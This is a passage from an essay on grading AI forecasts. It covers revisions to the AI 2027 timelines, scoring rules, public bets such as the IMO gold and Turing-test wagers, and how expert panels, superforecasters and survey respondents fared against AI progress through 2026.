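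With a slope of 1.206, time horizons that double every 5.5 months on the old test double every 4.6 months on the new one. Before the April update, Kokotajlo and Lifland both used 5.5 months. Afterwards Lifland used 4.5 and Kokotajlo used 4. They had other evidence for the change, including the new models, but the switch of tests could account for nearly all of Lifland's revision. The revision may still be right, because version 1.1 may be the better test and the old one may have understated the growth.

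Seven systems is also a small sample. When Costa left out one system at a time, the slope ranged from 1.126 to 1.275, and he estimates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 systems. Another problem is the heavy reliance on METR, which supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his collection. Those results share tasks and methods, so they may share errors and are not 52 independent confirmations. Costa wants anyone who publishes a dated forecast to name the version of the test, explain how it connects to earlier versions, and decide in advance how to score the forecast if the test changes.

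### Updating or moving the terms

There is a strong case that these revisions are honest updates. The group publishes its forecasts with dates and reasons, has revised them in both directions, and reports its own mistakes. A forecaster who never changed his mind after 2025 would have ignored much evidence. The April 2025 text is still online, so anyone can grade it as written.

One way to check whether a forecaster updates honestly is to see whether his next revision is predictable. If he already uses all the evidence he has, new evidence should be about as likely to push his date later as earlier. Kokotajlo's revisions have come in long runs in the same direction. His median for AGI moved earlier, from 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in late 2022, then moved later in steps until January 2026, and his dates have moved earlier at every update since. This suggests he tends to react too little at first.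 In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz similarly says that people who changed their forecasts after METR's report should have made much of the change months earlier. He thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not, and worries that some people are now overreacting.

One objection to updating so often is that the forecaster ends up with a forecast for every outcome. If AGI arrives in 2027, he can point to his 2022 forecast or the scenario's original title. If it arrives in 2028, he can point to his median at publication, and if it arrives in 2030, to his median from January 2026. None of these forecasts is dishonest, but a community that admires him will remember the one that came true.

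In August 2026, the group weakened the test further by announcing that its forecasts would from then on apply only if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns such as regulation, although some members had assumed the opposite when choosing their numbers. It was worth stating the condition openly, but the condition may never hold. Companies always face some nontechnical limit, such as a shortage of money, a planning dispute or a safety review, and any of these could excuse a missed prediction.

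The November forecast has a better condition, "no substantial deliberate slowdown", because people could at least observe a slowdown, but "substantial" is undefined. Anthropic and OpenAI had already paused some training in 2026 to investigate incidents, and the forecasters themselves are calling for an industry-wide pause, so they hope their condition will fail. They could define a substantial slowdown as, for instance, a halt of at least three months in training the most capable models at two of the three leading companies. If nothing like that happens, the forecast can be graded on whether its date was right.

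A grader can allow revisions and still test forecasters by scoring every version of a forecast. For example, the question might be whether AI outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. A forecast of 20%, like Kokotajlo's in early 2026, gets a penalty of 0.04 if the answer is no and 0.64 if it is yes. A forecast of 50%, the middle of the range the group gave in November, gets 0.25 either way. If the grader averages the penalties over the time each forecast stood, forecasters benefit from updating as soon as the evidence changes, and they can't choose afterwards which version counts.

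## Bets between opponents with written terms

Kokotajlo and Lifland chose the milestones in *AI 2027*, graded them and later replaced some. Someone who bets on a forecast has less freedom, because an opponent must accept the terms beforehand and will object to any later reinterpretation. Wired's *Long Bets* (2002) introduced a foundation for such bets. It called pronouncements about the future "usually just cheap talk" and said people tend to remember only the few that came true. The foundation would let any sceptic challenge anyone who made a grand claim to bet money on it.

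A bet tests a forecaster's sincerity along with his forecast, because anyone who exaggerates his confidence has to accept odds at which he expects to lose. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt pays Marcus Abramovitch $5,000 if there is no crash by the end of 2026, and Abramovitch pays Remmelt $25,000 if there is one. If the chance of a crash is p, Remmelt breaks even when 25,000p = 5,000(1 − p), so p is one in six, or about 17%. Their bet shows that Remmelt thinks the chance is higher than that and Abramovitch thinks it is lower, but not by how much.

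The two men found it hard to define a crash. They settled on any two of three conditions: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, and a quarter in which the chipmaker Nvidia sells less than $8.5 billion to data centres. AI companies' share prices could halve without meeting any of them, though most people would call that a crash.

### An AI gold medal by 2025

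The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest that gives school students two four-and-a-half-hour sessions to solve six very hard problems. In November 2021, Yudkowsky was arguing about the future of AI with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress than he did. They looked for a disagreement that would be settled soon, and found one in whether an AI would win an IMO gold medal by 2025.

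Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) set the terms of a bet with Yudkowsky on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest and work within its time limits. Christiano first put the probability below 4%, then raised it to 8% after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. He kept 4% for an AI solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky said "at least 16%". They staked what Christiano called "epistemic credit" rather than money. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher number, which would earn him more credit if he was right. Yudkowsky didn't, so Christiano treated his forecast as exactly 16%.

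In July 2025, Luong and Lockhart announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a Google DeepMind model had solved five of the six IMO problems within the time limit. IMO coordinators gave it 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. OpenAI reported the same score for its own model, graded by three former medallists. Google's systems had reached the silver standard a year earlier, but experts had to translate the problems for them and the computation took two to three days.

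The terms had caused trouble even before the result. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", and Christiano of an AI built before the contest. On the prediction site Manifold, traders in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* disagreed about whether a new model could win the bet by solving the 2024 problems. Christiano ruled that only the 2025 contest would count, then added a long list of conditions on the same Manifold question. A company couldn't claim partial credit, adjust its system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best one. He would accept the company's own grading if it looked defensible.

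Nobody outside the companies could check all of this. The IMO confirmed that Google's answers were correct but did not examine the system that produced them. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, warned that a team that might not otherwise reach bronze could win gold if it were given extra time, hints or a choice among several attempts. He declined to comment on any result whose method the company hadn't disclosed in advance. Google had given its model general hints and a collection of good solutions to other problems, but Christiano's conditions didn't forbid this. Christiano conceded, and the Manifold question resolved as a yes in December 2025.

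A small change in wording would have reversed the verdict. The two men based their terms on a public challenge that required the AI to be open-source before the contest began, a condition Yudkowsky had rejected as a "foolish little real-world obstacle". Another Manifold question, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), required only that some outsiders could use the model beforehand, and it resolved no.

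Neither company's model solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest under Christiano's definition. So the event he gave a 4% chance didn't happen, but this doesn't show that he forecast it better than Yudkowsky, who never gave a probability for it.

### What a two-to-one result is worth

Yudkowsky gave an AI a 16% chance of winning the gold medal, and Christiano gave it 8%. Yudkowsky had therefore assigned twice as much probability to what happened, which is a likelihood ratio of two to one. A reader who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by that ratio, or 67% to 33%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, and the same reader's trust in him would have risen only from 50% to 52%.

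The strict rule can't rank Yudkowsky and Christiano. Both thought a gold medal unlikely, so if asked for a plain yes or no in 2022, both would have said no and been discredited. Their Brier penalties are both high, at 0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano. A reader who commented under Christiano's post gave 30%, which he called "just an intuition", and scored better than either of them.

AI Forecast Ledger records the gold medal as a "hit" for Yudkowsky, although he had given it only a 16% chance. If no AI had won, the ledger would presumably have marked him wrong, even though he considered that outcome much more likely.

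Even two to one may be too generous. Christiano originally suggested that Yudkowsky should get double his weight if an AI won, but a commenter objected that neither man had put much effort into the question, and Christiano agreed it would be reasonable not to update much. The contest was also a noisy measure of AI's ability. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that five of that year's problems were easy or of medium difficulty by IMO standards, which had happened only once before since 2000, and the sixth was exceptionally hard. The AIs had no points to spare, so they might have missed gold in a more typical year.

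A few more questions like this wouldn't have settled much either. If Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right, the odds in his favor would double about one time in six and fall slightly the other times. Building a ten-to-one case for him would take about 67 independent questions of this kind on average. Opponents learn much more from questions on which one of them expects the event and the other doesn't, but Yudkowsky and Christiano couldn't find any that would be settled soon enough.

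Christiano also wrote that if he lost, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. Tetlock's experts often failed to keep commitments like these, but publishing them with the bet makes them harder to break.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus made a bet at much longer odds with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. If AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

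Brundage needs a 20-in-22 chance of winning, or 91%, to break even. The odds are very weak evidence of what Marcus believes, because he would accept them even if he thought AI had a 90% chance of succeeding. The two added a note asking readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. They also promised to donate the same sums whoever wins, so each risks only the choice of charity and some embarrassment.

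In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. If an optimist had given him 91%, a win for Brundage would favour the optimist by about five to one, and a loss would favour the Metaculus forecasters by about nine to one. Either result would be much stronger evidence than the gold medal, because the two forecasts are so far apart.

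A panel of judges approved by both men will decide the bet. The judges may take months and consult anyone. A task that nobody has tried to automate still counts as passed if the judges think AI could have done it by the deadline with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The AI may be tailored somewhat to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

The panel won't rule before the deadline, so this table gives only an estimate of how each task stood in early December 2026.

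| Task | Estimated position |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Plausible, but unproven |
| Read a new novel and answer questions about it | Probably met |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts | Disputed |
| Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Unproven |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Disputed |
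| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Close, but "bug-free" is a high bar |
| Write a Pulitzer-calibre book almost unaided | Not met |
| Write an Oscar-calibre screenplay almost unaided | Not met |
| Make a Nobel-calibre discovery almost unaided | Arguable, if mathematics counts |
| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably met |

At the end of 2025, jessicata thought AI could perhaps manage the reading task but not any four of the ten. Progress since then has been fastest in code and mathematics. By March 2026, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), though not perfectly. The table's assessment of proofs is based on AI's many computer-checked results in research mathematics. The bettors' test is stricter, because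 the AI has to convert twenty papers from different areas of mathematics without failing on any of them.

Marcus (2026) revisited the list in September in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* and argued that machines still make things up and can't write as well as the best human writers. The first criticism applies to the obituaries and legal briefs, but people make mistakes in these too, so the judges will have to decide what error rate to accept.

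Brundage's side of the bet is harder to win than "eight out of ten" suggests, because three of the tasks are the book, the screenplay and the scientific discovery. Even if AI does the other seven, he needs it to do one of these three, and he needs another for each of the seven that it fails. A reader commented that any of the three would show much more than general intelligence, and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal.

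Even so, the bet is a much better test than Benaich's "AGI 2027". Marcus and Brundage expect opposite results, and they agreed in advance that completing eight of the tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

### A Turing test by 2029

Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the first bet on the Long Bets site in 2002. Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. In a Turing test, judges chat by text with a machine and with people, and try to tell which is which. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

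Alan Turing had left out details such as how long the conversation should last. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the rules the two men use instead:

- Kurzweil and Kapor each take or fill one seat on a three-person committee, and those two members choose the third. The committee picks three judges and three human contestants whom the judges don't know.
- Each judge interviews the computer and the three people for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews per trial. A session has at least three trials.
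- The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human.
- The judges also rank the four contestants from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029, and the committee must hold a final session that year.

Even these rules have a gap, because they don't say how many of the three trials a computer has to pass. Suppose the judges can't tell a machine from the humans, so they rank the four contestants at random, and each judge calls the one he ranks lowest the machine. The machine would then pass a trial nine times in sixteen, or about 56% of the time. It would win about 92% of the time if one pass in three trials is enough, but only about 18% of the time if it must pass all three. Kurzweil and Kapor can still agree to amend rules that turn out to be inconsistent or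 unfair, and they should settle this point before anyone has a result to defend.

No computer has won the bet yet. In 2014 some people announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test, but *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found it lacking and didn't claim victory. This suggests he was sincere, since he had a strong incentive to accept the result. More recently, in a study that a trader cites on the Manifold question *AGI When?*, people picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. But they had chatted for only five minutes, and a machine's weaknesses are harder to spot in five minutes than in two hours.

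Forecasters mostly expect Kurzweil to win. Barnett's Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) stood at 85% in October 2025. In July 2025, Manifold traders put the chance at 60% in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which depends on the bet's organisers announcing him as the winner.

The main obstacle may now be that nobody wants to build a machine suited to the test. As of May 2026, traders discussing *AGI When?* knew of no test planned before 2029. One argued that companies train their models to be honest, so none will produce a model that lies about being human for hours, and Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the rules. Another thought that one of the two men might concede. Marcus and Brundage avoided this problem by counting what AI could do at modest cost, even if nobody has made it do so, but their judges may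 have to rule on a machine that doesn't exist.

### The limits of betting

A bet tests whether forecasters believe their predictions only if losing the money would matter to them. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong about*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk to bet on his forecasts for AI. When Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025, Marcus offered him another bet, which an investor raised to $10 million (*$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*). In August 2026 Musk predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level. Marcus says he offered Musk $1 million over each of the 2024 and 2026 forecasts and got no reply. Musk's silence proves little, because he is so rich that even $10 million would hardly matter to him. People like him have more to lose in reputation,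 and ignoring the offers has done little damage to his.

Long bets also tie up money, so a person can be fairly sure he is right and still have a good reason not to bet. At 5% a year, $20,000 invested in 2002 would be worth about $75,000 by 2029. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* calls the site dysfunctional and poorly structured, partly after comparing its bets with what the same money would earn in the stock market. Shorter bets reduce the lost return, and so would investing the stakes until the deadline.

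Written terms can also miss what the opponents disagree about. In 2022 Barnett and Besiroglu offered an even bet to people who expected AGI soon. They bet that no more than one of several milestones would occur by January 2026, including a score above 80% on every subject in a well-known multiple-choice exam for AI. According to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of the two later admitted that his timelines had been too long and that they had chosen the milestones badly. Bettors can avoid this problem by asking beforehand whether the loser would change his mind, and rewriting the terms if he wouldn't. Naming a judge also helps. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, the bettors wrote down their conditions and asked Mowshowitz to decide the outcome if they couldn't agree.

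A pessimist who bets on human extinction can't collect his winnings. Yudkowsky and Christiano faced a similar problem when they discussed betting on very fast economic growth. Christiano noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended, so the bet would have to pay Yudkowsky when the end looked close. Christiano found this unsatisfying.

Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect after it does, so the sceptic usually pays in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if the chance of doom is 50%. If the world survives, Caplan earns about 5.5% a year above inflation, so he might have made the same deal as an ordinary loan.

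A bet in which the sceptic pays now and the pessimist repays later if everyone is still alive works poorly for moderate pessimists. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance within ten years, like Hubinger, would break even by taking $1,000 now and repaying $1,111. That is about 1% a year, well below ordinary interest rates. For someone who gives extinction a 90% chance, the repayment would be $10,000, and few people would promise that unless they believed their forecast. But the sceptic then has to trust someone who expects to be dead by the deadline to keep enough money to repay the debt. The pessimist could pledge a house as security and keep living in it until then.

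People who bet tend to be unusually confident, comfortable with risk and able to afford a loss. Some may bet for publicity, and others as insurance. A programmer who fears losing his job to AI could sensibly bet on rapid progress, even at slightly unfavourable odds, because he would win the money when he most needed it.

The choice of question can be just as unrepresentative. Christiano thought he had done badly on the gold medal partly because Yudkowsky had picked the point where they disagreed most. A forecaster who makes a hundred claims will have a few weak ones, and a clever opponent will bet only on those. The result is fair evidence about the claim they bet on, but makes the forecaster look worse than he is. The two sides could take turns choosing questions, or draw them at random from a list they wrote together.

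## Expert panels and superforecasters

People who bet against each other choose the claim they bet on, so the result is weak evidence about the accuracy of their other beliefs. The organisers of a forecasting panel write the questions and ask every participant the same ones. They can also collect forecasts from people who would never bet in public, and can keep asking the same people for years.

### How LEAP works

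The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts answered at least one of the panel's first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

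Roughly every month, experts receive a survey of five or six questions, which typically takes them 44 minutes. They receive $2,000 a year. The institute also gives prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules like Brier's, under which people do best by stating the probability they believe. It collects written reasons for the forecasts as well.

The experts who accept an invitation differ somewhat from those who don't. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the results hardly changed. But reweighting can't correct the results if the company staff who reply think differently from their colleagues who don't.

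Most surveys of AI researchers get answers from different people each time, so the median may change only because the respondents did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that surveying the same panel again may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

LEAP panellists see each question's resolution criteria before they answer. For one question, they forecast the best score any AI will have achieved by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031 on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems that take experts hours or days. Epoch AI, the research group that built the test, supplies the score. If Epoch changes the old problems or stops reporting scores, the institute can have the original set run again or consult at least three outside experts. Costa wanted forecasters to settle in advance what happens when a test changes,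 and these criteria cover that.

### Questions that the panel itself decides

No agency publishes a figure for overall AI progress, so the institute wrote slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the end of 2030. It asked experts to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, in December 2030, that each scenario fit best. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid", and Murphy and colleagues reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

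The share of panellists expected to choose a scenario is different from the probability that most of them will choose it. Suppose a panellist is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of her colleagues to choose "rapid". She should answer 23% for "rapid", although she sees no chance that the majority will choose it. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record that critics pointed this out and the institute revised its wording.

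*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* objects to the same question because it offers only three options. Even the slow scenario has AI doing about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, so anyone who expected less had nowhere to say so. As it happens, METR's 27-hour time horizon for the best public models suggests that AI has already passed the "slow" level for 2030 in software. (METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance jobs, and the scenario also includes household robots that can unload a dishwasher.)

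The institute's question about AGI depends on a vote as well. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The standard is human performance in 2025.
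- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date applies only if the panel does agree at some point. If the median answers are treated as one person's view, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. An even chance overall requires a conditional probability of 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. The unconditional median, the kind Kokotajlo gives, would therefore be about 2057.

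Other groups give much earlier dates. As of February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. But Metaculus uses a different definition, with four conditions, and LEAP's definition is so strict that an AI that outdid top professionals in every office job except one would not meet it. Some unknown part of the gap between the two forecasts therefore comes from the definitions rather than from different expectations of AI.

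### Superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run a forecasting tournament for IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. He and his colleagues called the most accurate 2% of participants each year superforecasters. The superforecasters stayed accurate from one year to the next, so they weren't just lucky. Others have since earned the title on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Questions in the tournament and on the site were mostly about geopolitics.

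Superforecasters are still good at general questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 their Brier score on the institute's forecasting benchmark was 0.081, against 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. This is a better kind of standing than Simon's or Hinton's prizes, because they earned it by passing the fulfilment test many times. It resembles the standing of the Talmud's established prophet, whom people could heed without a sign. But superforecasters earned theirs on other subjects, so one has to check whether it carries over to AI.

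The institute has checked. In 2022 it brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 172 questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. By September 2025 it could score 38 of them. Four were about AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

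| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected too little progress in AI, and superforecasters expected much less than experts. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

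In both fields, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did. That made them more accurate about the climate and less accurate about AI, and over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. Neither individual superforecasters nor individual experts beat a simple rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the existing trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. People who have done well on such questions have probably learned to expect little change, and this made their forecasts about language models worse.

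### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Late in 2024 the website AI Digest invited its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people did. They weren't typical of the public or even of AI researchers. Most of those with experience in AI had worked in it for five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results:

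| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
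| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The respondents forecast benchmarks well. They were too optimistic about repairing software, too pessimistic about hacking, and close on the rest. They did worse on events outside the tests, predicting more than three times the actual level of public concern about technology. They also underestimated revenue almost twofold, although they were more excited about AI than nearly anybody. The revenue forecasts were low partly because the starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date. It used an OpenAI number from August 2024, and the true total that December was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also underestimated growth, saying they expected revenue to double or triple in a year when it grew by a factor of 4.8. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

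They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three happened, for an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. Nobody could score a fourth forecast, about persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April 2025. A question that relies on a company's internal categories needs a rule for how to resolve it if the company drops them.

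The 40% forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect only because some respondents had seen o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, this meant that by the end of 2024 it had already beaten the median forecast that earlier respondents had made for the end of 2025. Those earlier forecasts were far too low, while people who answered after the announcement gave much higher numbers. A fair grader would score the two groups separately, or at least record what each could have known.

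Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, registered her answers a week before o3 was announced and still came third. In her review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she says she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and "completely bombed" on revenue, which she had forecast at about $17 billion.

### Todd's comparison

Benjamin Todd joined LEAP in August 2025, so his comparison of forecasters includes his own registered answers. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated the speed of AI progress the most, and experts somewhat less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and eighteen months, which also fits Amodei's forecast about Anthropic's code.

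Forecasts of AI progress on FrontierMath were far too low. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The median LEAP expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

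In the panel's more recent survey, from April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to be about three and a half hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR had already credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

The forecasters disagreed about revenue. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd predicted $225 billion for the leading companies, which he concedes may be too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and they were right.

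Todd says two errors made him underestimate AI progress. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also underrated small gains on hard tests. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of only two points, but it doubles the number of problems solved, so it is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

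### The mathematics miss

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven famous unsolved problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved one by 2025. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a December 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Todd, their median date for AI to solve an open problem comparable to these was about 2054.

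AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the flow of fluids, in September 2026. In November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the pattern of the prime numbers. The researchers' median forecast was 28 years too late for Navier–Stokes.

A median forecast of 2054 doesn't mean the researchers thought a solution in 2026 was impossible. A researcher who gave even odds of a solution within thirty years, and thought it equally likely in each year the problems remained open, would have given about a 4% chance to a solution within the first 21 months. A single researcher with that median could therefore blame bad luck, but it is much harder to excuse the same miss by a whole profession forecasting its own subject.

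LEAP's panellists did a little better in August and September 2025, when they estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off".

The Brier score distinguishes poorly between forecasts this far off, because its penalty can never exceed 1. Todd's penalty is 0.93 squared, or 0.86, and a forecast of 0.1% would have received 0.998, hardly any worse. The logarithmic penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them better. Todd's is 2.66, compared with 6.91 for a forecast of 0.1% and 0.69 for a forecast of 50%.

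However, Todd's 7% appears to be his answer to the LEAP question, and he may yet be right under its terms. The question resolves "No" unless there is a credible report from the Clay institute that someone has found a solution. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, read Clay's rules before answering. He explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that Clay waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance among mathematicians. This took seven years for the problem that people had already solved. A solution from September 2026 can't meet the two-year rule before September 2028, so the 2027 question will probably resolve "No" even if AI has found one.

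| Forecast for the end of 2027 | Penalties if the 2026 solution counts (Brier, logarithmic) | Penalties if the question resolves "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Mayland, 2% | 0.96, 3.91 | 0.0004, 0.02 |
| Todd, 7% | 0.86, 2.66 | 0.005, 0.07 |
| Median LEAP expert, 10% | 0.81, 2.30 | 0.01, 0.11 |
| Anyone who said 50% | 0.25, 0.69 | 0.25, 0.69 |

The order reverses depending on whether the question is about AI, which puts Mayland last, or about Clay's procedures, which puts him first. He knew he was answering the second, and enjoyed finding a detail that let him put his forecast "almost to zero". His forecasts for later dates, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040, show his view of AI, and both are well above the experts' medians.

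It would be odd to give all the panellists who said 5% the same mark, and their written reasons help a grader distinguish between them. Some cited Clay's waiting period, and nothing that happened in 2026 counts against them. Others wrote that the present kind of AI cannot do creative mathematics and that an entirely new design would be necessary. They were wrong about AI, and that should still count against them if the answer in December 2027 is "No".

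The optimists' main evidence was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as Navier–Stokes. Many forecasters with low estimates ignored the remark or dismissed it as company talk. Mayland gave it more weight than anything else in his forecast, after asking himself whether Hassabis was "a serious person". AI did solve Navier–Stokes, about two months after the period Hassabis had suggested, but the solution came from OpenAI rather than Google DeepMind.

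Metaculus users were divided as well. Before the September result, their forecast on isinlor's (2020) question, *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI*, stood at 38%. This was the least inaccurate of the forecasts, but the question was also easier because it was about who would solve the next problem and set no early date. On Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), the median forecast from seventeen forecasters was December 2035 for an AI working alone, with the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal.

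### One mistake counted many times

Superforecasters may still have something to offer on AI, despite so many misses in one direction, but the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament seem to count against them. The experts gave the actual outcome 2.3 times as much probability as the superforecasters did on the MATH question, and 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as much on the other three. If the questions were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to one.

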